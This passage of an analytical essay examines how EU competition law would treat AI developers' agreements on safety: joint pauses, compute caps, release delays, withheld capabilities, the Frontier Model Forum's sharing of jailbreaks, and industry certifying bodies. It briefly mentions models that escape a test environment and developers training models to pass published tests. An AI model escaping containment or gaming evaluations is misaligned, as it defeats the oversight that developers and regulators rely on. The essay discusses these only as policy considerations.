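They can also argue that a pause is not a core cartel. A company that stops training new models can still supply its current ones to as many customers as it likes. If a court accepted this, it would have to study the context closely and could find a restriction by object only if the agreement had a "manifest anticompetitive rationale" (*CD Tondela*, paragraph 41).

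Axios quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment (making an AI system act as its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Few industries describe their own products this way, and a court that considers how a market works in practice should not ignore it.

An emergency alone is not enough. The pandemic mattered in *CD Tondela* because it disrupted how clubs compete, and AI developers would need to show a similar link between slowing down and competition.

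### Can a slowdown promote competition?

Safety by itself is a neutral aim, so under *CD Tondela* the developers would have to argue that a slower race improves competition in some other respect.

The developers' best argument is that rivals in a hurry neglect quality. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry-led standards and more coordination on pace to avoid a competitive "race to the bottom". The argument is strongest for qualities that buyers cannot see. Suppose one maker tests its gas heaters for three months and another for a week. The heaters look equally safe in the shop, so the careful maker loses the winter's sales to its faster rival and may test less next year. If both agree to test for three months, neither loses sales by being careful, and they can still compete on price and design.

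This account has some force, but it supports a slowdown less than it first appears to. If two heater makers both wait three months, buyers still cannot tell which heater is safer. Buyers could tell from comparable test results, and each maker could then choose its own release date. The same is true of AI models, so a court could conclude that a pause addresses the wrong problem.

The Court also considered a similar argument in *API*, that underpaid hauliers neglect safety. It treated this argument only as a possible justification for the price floor, and rejected it.

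Much of the danger also falls on people who are not customers. A business will pay for an AI agent that does not delete its files, so this kind of safety is part of the product's quality, and companies can compete on it. The business gains much less from safeguards that stop criminals from using the same model to attack a hospital. Preventing that attack may be the more important aim, but it remains neutral for competition.

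Finally, not everyone accepts that competition makes AI less safe. Stanciuc reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued after Amodei's essay that competition already gives laboratories an incentive to build safely. The EU's antitrust chief appears to hold a similar view. If they are right, a slowdown removes competition without preserving any.

### How far the football analogy goes

The clubs in *CD Tondela* had a better argument than AI developers would have, because clubs need opponents and a league may lose value if one club becomes too strong. When one AI developer gets far ahead, its customers get a better model, and the size of its lead does not matter to them. Developers therefore cannot defend a pause on the ground that it lets weaker rivals catch up.

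AI companies depend on one another for public trust. A serious accident at one might frighten customers away from all of them or lead governments to intervene. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls. Developers might argue that a pause protects a market in which they can all keep competing.

Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggests a comparison with airlines, which people judge by whether they are on time and do not crash (Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Airlines also share a reputation for safety, but if they all agreed to halve their flights to protect it, they would be limiting output to protect demand for their own product. The beef processors also said they were protecting their industry. Airlines would have a much stronger case if they agreed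 to ground one type of aircraft until its maker repaired a faulty valve, because passengers could still choose among the other flights and the agreement would end with the repair.

The same reasoning favours narrow agreements among AI developers. If researchers found a single method that let outsiders take control of every leading model, a two-week halt to new releases while the companies fixed it would have a clear cause and end. A general slowdown has neither, because nobody knows when the technology will be safe enough to continue.

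### A joint pause

If the leading developers agreed that for six months none of them would train a model more capable than the best one now on sale, the agreement would probably be a restriction by object. These companies compete mainly to offer better models, and the agreement would stop that competition among all of them.

A conditional pause is easier to defend. A developer stops training if its own model fails an agreed test, for instance by escaping from a closed test environment, and resumes once it has fixed the fault. Companies whose models pass can carry on, so the agreement does not set a common speed for the group. A court might well examine it by its effects. But if one company's failure stopped everyone, the agreement would again work as a joint pause.

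Developers could also pause only AI research done by AI systems, the kind of development addressed in the July letter. People could still improve the models, so this limits technical development less than a full pause, although the difference shrinks as AI systems do more of the research.

If an agreed pause did avoid being classified as a restriction by object, its supporters would still have to prove it was necessary. Opponents would cite OpenAI's unilateral decision to pause some of its work as evidence that developers can pause without an agreement. Supporters could reply that OpenAI paused only part of its development and that rivals remained free to overtake the company.

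### A cap on training compute

The effect of a cap depends on how the developers set it. Suppose company A trained its best model with 10 units of compute and company B used 4.

- Under a common ceiling of 12 units, B can triple its compute and catch up, while A has little room to grow.
- Under a rule that nobody may increase compute by more than 50% a year, A can use 22.5 units after two years and B can use 9. A still has two and a half times as much, however much money B raises.

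The growth limit preserves the companies' relative positions, like the levy in *Beef Industry*, which discouraged processors from growing at their rivals' expense. A court would very probably call the growth limit a restriction by object.

The common ceiling is less harmful because B can catch up and both companies can look for better ways to use the same compute. It still directly limits technical development and investment, so it would probably be a restriction by object too. Motor racing federations also limit engines and let teams compete on design, but they do so to produce a good race, whereas AI developers don't sell a contest between their models.

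Companies that agree to a cap also need to check that everyone respects it. If they tell one another how much compute they use and plan to buy, they reveal when their next models are likely to appear and how strong those models may be. That exchange could infringe Article 101 even if the cap itself did not. An independent auditor who reports only whether each company has complied would avoid most of this problem.

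### An agreed release delay

A fixed delay restricts competition less than a pause, because the companies keep developing models. A developer that would have released a model every January releases one every March instead, so customers wait two months longer for each model but still get a new one every year. A company that finishes a month before its rival also keeps its one-month lead.

An agreement among AI developers on a common release date removes the reward for being first, so it is probably a restriction by object. If every developer must wait until 1 March, for example, none gains a lead over its rivals by finishing in December.

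The hardest case is a minimum period between the end of training and release, counted separately for each company. If nothing has to happen during that period, the agreement only keeps finished products from customers, and a court would probably treat it like a limit on output. If the companies must use the time for specified tests, they have a better explanation for the delay, especially if they publish results that customers can compare. The agreement then has a pro-competitive aim, and a court could reasonably decide to examine its effects.

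The developers would still have to meet the conditions of the Wouters exception. A rule that lets them release each model as soon as it passes the tests would be much easier to justify than one that delays every model for the same length of time.

### A promise to withhold a capability

Much depends on whether the capability has lawful buyers. If developers agree that their models will not explain how to make a nerve agent, they give up almost no legitimate business. Such an agreement would be difficult to classify as a restriction by object, and a challenger might not even be able to show that it appreciably affects competition.

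Finding security flaws in software is different because, although criminals can use this ability to break into a company's systems, the company can use it to find and repair the flaws first. If all the leading developers promised not to sell it, many lawful customers would lose a valuable product. A court could then treat the promise as an agreement to limit production.

Developers could instead agree to sell such a capability only to customers they have checked. This restricts competition less, as long as each developer decides for itself which customers to approve. If they share a list of approved customers, a company missing from it cannot buy from any of them, and the agreement begins to resemble joint control over access to a market.

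The wording of an agreement also matters. A promise not to help anyone modify a dangerous virus targets a particular misuse, while a promise not to release any model above a certain level of capability in biology would also hold back medical research. The broader promise is more likely to be a restriction by object, and under the exception its supporters would have to explain why the narrower one would not have been as effective.

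For all four arrangements, the exception also requires that the rule can achieve its aim. If another developer gives away a model with the same dangerous capability, criminals can still get it even though the signatories' customers cannot get it from them. A pause is also ineffective if it leaves out a developer close behind the leaders. An agreement therefore needs enough participants to work, but it restricts competition more as more competitors join.

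### What changed in December 2023

Before the sports judgments, developers could have argued that the exception applied even if their agreement appeared to have an anticompetitive object, though they would still have had to show it was proportionate. They can now rely on the exception only if a court first finds that the agreement does not restrict competition by object.

| Arrangement | Before December 2023 | Since December 2023 |
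|---|---|---|
| Joint pause | Developers could plead the danger under the exception and argue about proportionality | The exception is probably closed to a general pause but may remain open to a conditional one |
| Cap on training compute | The same argument was available, though a growth limit would have been hard to call proportionate | The exception is probably closed, so developers need measurable gains under Article 101(3) |
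| Release delay | The main dispute would have been whether a shorter delay was enough | The developers must first show that the delay is more than an agreement to withhold finished products |
| Withheld capability | The exception was available | The exception is still available for a narrow promise, but probably not for a broad one with many lawful buyers |

The change therefore affects the broadest agreements most. Someone who believes that AI development as a whole is dangerous will want a general pause, which is the agreement least likely to qualify for the exception. Its supporters would have to rely on Article 101(3) and quantify the danger.

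### Hua and Belfield's assessment five years later

Hua and Belfield warned in 2021 that EU competition law reaches foreign companies and that uncertainty might deter useful cooperation. Both warnings still hold. In *ISU* the Court confirmed that a body cannot avoid the EU competition rules by being based in Switzerland, so a pact signed in California would not be exempt either. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thought uncertainty about US antitrust law might also deter laboratories from joint safety testing, even when the testing was clearly beneficial. Amodei's request for a waiver partly supports this concern, although Altman's reply shows that companies judge the risk differently.

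The optimism that careful drafting would avoid serious trouble needs revising. It remains reasonable for joint safety tests or warnings about newly discovered faults, because companies can usually cooperate on these without limiting what they develop or sell. It is also reasonable for a conditional pause or a narrow promise to withhold a capability, where a few words can decide whether a court examines the agreement's object or its effects. But no drafting can remove the limit on development from a general pause or a compute cap, because that limit is what the parties want. In 2021 the parties' lawyers could still have hoped to justify it under the Wouters exception by describing the danger well.

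## Common safety standards and approval bodies for AI

A general pause stops developers from offering better models, so the Wouters exception probably does not cover it. Under many other safety arrangements, developers exchange warnings, measure dangers in the same way or promise a minimum level of care, but remain free to compete because each still decides what to sell and when. EU competition law is much more permissive towards these arrangements, unless a group of developers gains the power to decide whether other companies' models reach customers.

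### The Frontier Model Forum

The main existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta.

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share safety information. Their technical experts and lawyers had helped to define its scope, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

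- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share who may be behind an attack and how it works.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

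By February 2026 members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum's *Progress Update* adds that its legal arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. The Forum also planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that build the most advanced models.

The Forum does not control market access in any of these roles. Members share voluntarily, and a company can sell a model in the EU without joining the Forum or asking for its approval. The framework requirements therefore do not apply to the Forum. They might apply if no developer could keep a model secure without the Forum's warnings, but opening the exchange to outsiders would reduce that risk.

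### Shared test methods

In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale covers how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. Security specialists already rate software flaws in a similar way. A developer that uses the scale still decides for itself whether a high score calls for an urgent repair, a later release or no action.

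Such a scale seems unlikely to restrict competition. Under the European Commission's Horizontal Guidelines, a standard normally raises no problem if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and every company can use it on fair terms. The scale also has a pro-competitive aim, because it makes results comparable.

A test method can still favour the companies that wrote it. Suppose three developers that run their models only on their own servers write a test that awards points for how quickly a company can cut off a dangerous user. A developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scores zero however safe its model is. This does little harm while customers ignore the score, but if banks and hospitals start to demand a high one, the test limits who can sell to them.

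### Common minimum safeguards

Suppose eight developers agree not to release a model until outside experts have checked whether it helps people make biological weapons. Unlike a shared scale, this agreement limits what each company may do, and customers can no longer buy an unchecked model from any of the eight. But the companies still compete on price, quality and speed, and each can release its model as soon as the check is complete.

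A court would probably judge such an agreement by its effects, because its content does not resemble price fixing or a limit on output. A challenger might be unable to show an appreciable restriction, especially if all eight companies already ran the check. If the challenger did show one, the developers could still rely on the exception, but they would have to prove that a milder measure, such as publishing whether each company had run the check, would prevent fewer accidents.

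The agreement must leave members free to exceed the minimum, which the carmakers' pact in the diesel case did not. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. If developers agreed not to exceed the common minimum, or not to advertise that they did, they would end that competition, and a court would probably find a restriction by object. Agreeing on a surcharge to recover the cost of the checks would also be price fixing.

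### Safety warnings and release plans

Companies compete harder when they do not know what their rivals will do next. If an AI developer learns that a rival will release nothing before the autumn, it can slow its own work and keep its prices where they are. In *Banco BPN*, the Court of Justice accepted that exchanging information can restrict competition by object even without any other agreement, for instance if banks tell one another how they intend to change their interest margins. Exchanging release plans would carry a similar risk for AI developers.

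By contrast, a company that receives a warning about a jailbreak can repair its own model without learning anything about its rival's prices, customers or launch dates. The sender may give up a security advantage, but both companies' customers are safer.

One message can contain both kinds of information. Suppose a developer writes to its rivals: "Our new model can break into a hospital network unaided. Here is how we stop it. We launch in six weeks." The rivals need the first two sentences to protect the public, but they don't need the launch date.

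Capabilities of concern are the most difficult category. The Forum's 2025 announcement referred to "capability advances", whereas its later description covers only capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The narrower wording is legally safer because an advance in translation, for example, is mainly commercial news. But disclosing even a dangerous capability can reveal a company's plans. If rivals are told that an unreleased model is unusually good at finding software flaws, they also learn how strong the developer's next product for security firms will be.

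Developers can reduce this risk by reporting dangers to independent staff, who describe them to the other developers without naming the company or the model. They can also limit the information to safety teams that do not plan releases. These precautions would also help under the Wouters exception, because a company cannot show that revealing its plans was necessary if it could have given the same warning without revealing them.

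In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked attempts to steal their technology. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) calls this a strong first step, but argues that further sharing will need more explicit government oversight. Protecting trade secrets is largely an economic aim, so the companies could not invoke the exception on that ground alone. They may not need the exception if they exchange only the technical signs of an attack. If they also agreed which customers to cut off, a wrongly suspected company could lose access to all three suppliers at once.

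### Two charters for a certifying body

Suppose five leading developers set up an association to certify AI models. The large cloud providers, which rent out the computers that most customers use to run AI, agree to refuse uncertified models. Nearly everyone who wants to sell a powerful model in the EU therefore needs a certificate. The association could adopt either of two charters:

| | Discretionary charter | Rule-based charter |
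|---|---|---|
| Decision | Members vote on each model | Staff apply published criteria, and members have no vote |
| Deadline | None | 30 days, with one extension of 15 days for stated reasons |
| Outsiders | Members decide what to ask of them | The same tests and fees apply to members, outsiders and open-weight developers |
| Sanctions | Members choose the penalty | A scale from a warning to withdrawal of the certificate, according to seriousness and duration |
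| Appeal | To the same members | To independent arbitrators, then to a court in the EU |

Suppose an AI approval body's charter lets its members decide applications at their discretion. A start-up applies with a model that is cheaper than any member's. After four months, the members vote against it, citing safety.

The framework requirements apply because the association controls access to the market and its members compete with the applicant. A start-up could in theory build its own data centres, but that would not help the association's case, just as the theoretical chance to play outside the UEFA system did not help UEFA's.

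The charter fails the requirements because it contains no criteria. The start-up therefore cannot prepare for the approval decision, and a court cannot check it. The dangers of AI may justify an approval rule, but not one without criteria. Like the FIFA and UEFA rules, the charter restricts competition by object, so the Wouters exception is not available.

As in *ISU*, a good reason for one refusal would not justify the rules, even if the start-up's model was dangerous. The members could still claim an exemption under Article 101(3), but an unlimited power to exclude competitors would almost certainly fail its requirement that effective competition remain.

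Under the rule-based charter, the same start-up can read the criteria before it trains its model, gets an answer within 45 days and can appeal to someone who does not compete with it. On paper the charter meets the framework requirements, but the association would face two practical difficulties.

The association must publish its criteria, but if it also publishes every test question, developers can train their models to pass. It could publish the subjects, the scoring method and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret. A rejected applicant would get reasons, and the arbitrators could see the questions in confidence.

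Equal treatment of open-weight developers is harder. A condition that every developer must be able to withdraw its model after release applies to all equally, but an open-weight developer cannot meet it once people have downloaded copies. The association might reply that this makes open-weight models more dangerous. Its rule would be easier to defend if it tested for the danger directly, for instance by checking whether a model can help make a weapon after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. An open-weight developer could pass that test, though it might find it harder than others.

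Even with a proper framework, a court would examine the charter's content, context and aims. The *RRC Sports* ruling on FIFA's licence for agents helps the developers only partly, because FIFA does not compete with agents. The cloud providers' joint refusal also calls for close scrutiny, because it shuts out uncertified competitors. If the criteria measure only danger and a careful newcomer can meet them, a court could reasonably assess the charter by its effects.

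Those effects would probably be appreciable, because uncertified models would lose most of their customers. The association would then have to satisfy the exception, and the hardest part would be proving that the cloud providers' refusal is necessary. A label would restrict competition less, since customers could see which models had passed and decide for themselves.

Whether a label would work as well depends on who suffers the harm. A label is probably enough for tests of reliability, because customers want a reliable model for their own sake. It would do less to prevent misuse that harms other people, and criminals may even prefer a model without a label. The refusal is therefore easier to justify for tests of dangerous misuse.

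A court could examine the misuse tests and the reliability tests separately, as the Court of Justice of the EU requires for provisions with different aims (*ROGON*, paragraph 67). It could then uphold the association's refusal for models that fail the misuse tests, but not for those that fail only the reliability tests. Under the discretionary charter, a court would not reach the question of which tests are necessary.

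The threshold for requiring a certificate also matters. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, notes that EU law singles out models trained with 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), while California and New York use 10^26. If the association chose the higher figure, a newcomer could use up to ten times as much computing power before it needed a certificate. The lower figure would cover more of the dangerous models, but also more small competitors.

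### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A body with some of these functions may soon exist. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers.

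Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Its enforcement powers were still unspecified.

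李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation. Its founders had not settled who could join or whether it would run tests itself. They did not expect to include Meta and many open-weight developers in the first round, but the authority's standards could apply to those developers later if their models became capable enough.

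These plans do not yet show which charter the authority would resemble. If it only publishes standards and each developer decides whether to follow them, it has no power over market access. If cloud providers or large customers start to require its approval, the framework requirements will probably apply. Certifying auditors can also restrict competition, since an audit firm without a certificate may lose its clients. The accountants' body in *OTOC* was challenged under competition law over a similar power to approve training providers.

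Leaving Meta and open-weight developers out of the first round spares them the cost of an evaluation. But if they also have no say in the standards, their competitors will write rules that may later apply to them. The authority could avoid much of this problem by letting them help draft the standards from the beginning.

### When a rule is no longer the developers' own

A company that obeys a safety law does not infringe Article 101 just because its rivals obey the same law. The position is less clear when companies help write a rule or adopt one that a government supports. Under *ROGON*, government encouragement alone does not turn private rules into public measures.

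The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a public measure than to an agreement among developers. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from AI companies and others, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. As Felstead notes, Article 55 of that act already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report on them. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in another way that they meet their legal duties.

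A developer that independently decides to sign the code has not made an agreement with its rivals. But if the developers later met and agreed on how little testing the code allows, or on how long each would wait before a release, they would be making their own rules.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei outlined legislation that would go further than the code. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

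Developers would be complying with US law if the US Congress imposed that wait, but if they agreed among themselves to observe it before Congress acted, Article 101 could apply to their agreement. Amodei's essay also describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. A company may take such steps alone, but it would come closer to a concerted practice if it told its rivals that it would keep waiting only as long as they did.

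An industry body with a mandate from Congress would be a harder case. *ROGON* refers to powers that a Member State has conferred and effectively controls, and the United States is not a Member State. An EU court might therefore treat the standards as the decision of an association, even if US law gave the body the power to adopt them.

The planned standards authority has even less public backing. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan stalled, and 李 reports that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. Under EU competition law, standards written in response would still count as the companies' own.

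### Fear of antitrust law and fear of the incumbents

Felstead argues that fear of antitrust action may deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if that fear is unfounded. He cites a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what AI companies may do together. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has also called for "clearer frameworks and protections" for sharing information.

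The argument is plausible, because a company bears the cost of a lawsuit itself while much of the benefit of safer AI goes to others. A few public statements in favour of a slowdown were enough to prompt a lawsuit against four companies in California. But it is hard to measure how much cooperation the law prevents. The Forum's members have exchanged warnings since 2025, so antitrust law has not stopped all cooperation. Their lawyers may have kept useful information out of the agreement, but Felstead notes that very few details of how the exchange works are public.

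Critics of the large developers fear the opposite, that companies will use safety as a reason to cooperate against their competitors. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* he objects to the leading companies writing them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also asks whether the industry should regulate itself. He agrees with Anthropic's head, Amodei, that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

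Established companies can harm newcomers without refusing them certificates. If certification costs €5 million per model, a developer with annual revenue of €10 billion spends 0.05% of it on each certificate, while a start-up with €20 million spends 25%. Delays are also harder on a start-up that has no older model to sell in the meantime. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that a government agency for AI would "create long queues" of models awaiting approval, Fortune reported. A private body could also create queues, but its members would profit from a competitor's wait.

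These costs do not show that common safety rules are a pretext. A small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so exempting every newcomer would leave a gap. A certifying body could instead link its fees to revenue and require the most expensive tests only for the most capable models.

Exchanging warnings rarely harms competitors, but it is where legal uncertainty does the most damage. Newcomers have most to fear from a body that controls access to the market. A general antitrust exemption would address the uncertainty but increase the risk to newcomers, because it could free a certifying body from the framework requirements. Guidance limited to technical safety information would avoid this. The European Commission can already give companies informal guidance on new questions of competition law, but this would not bind the courts.
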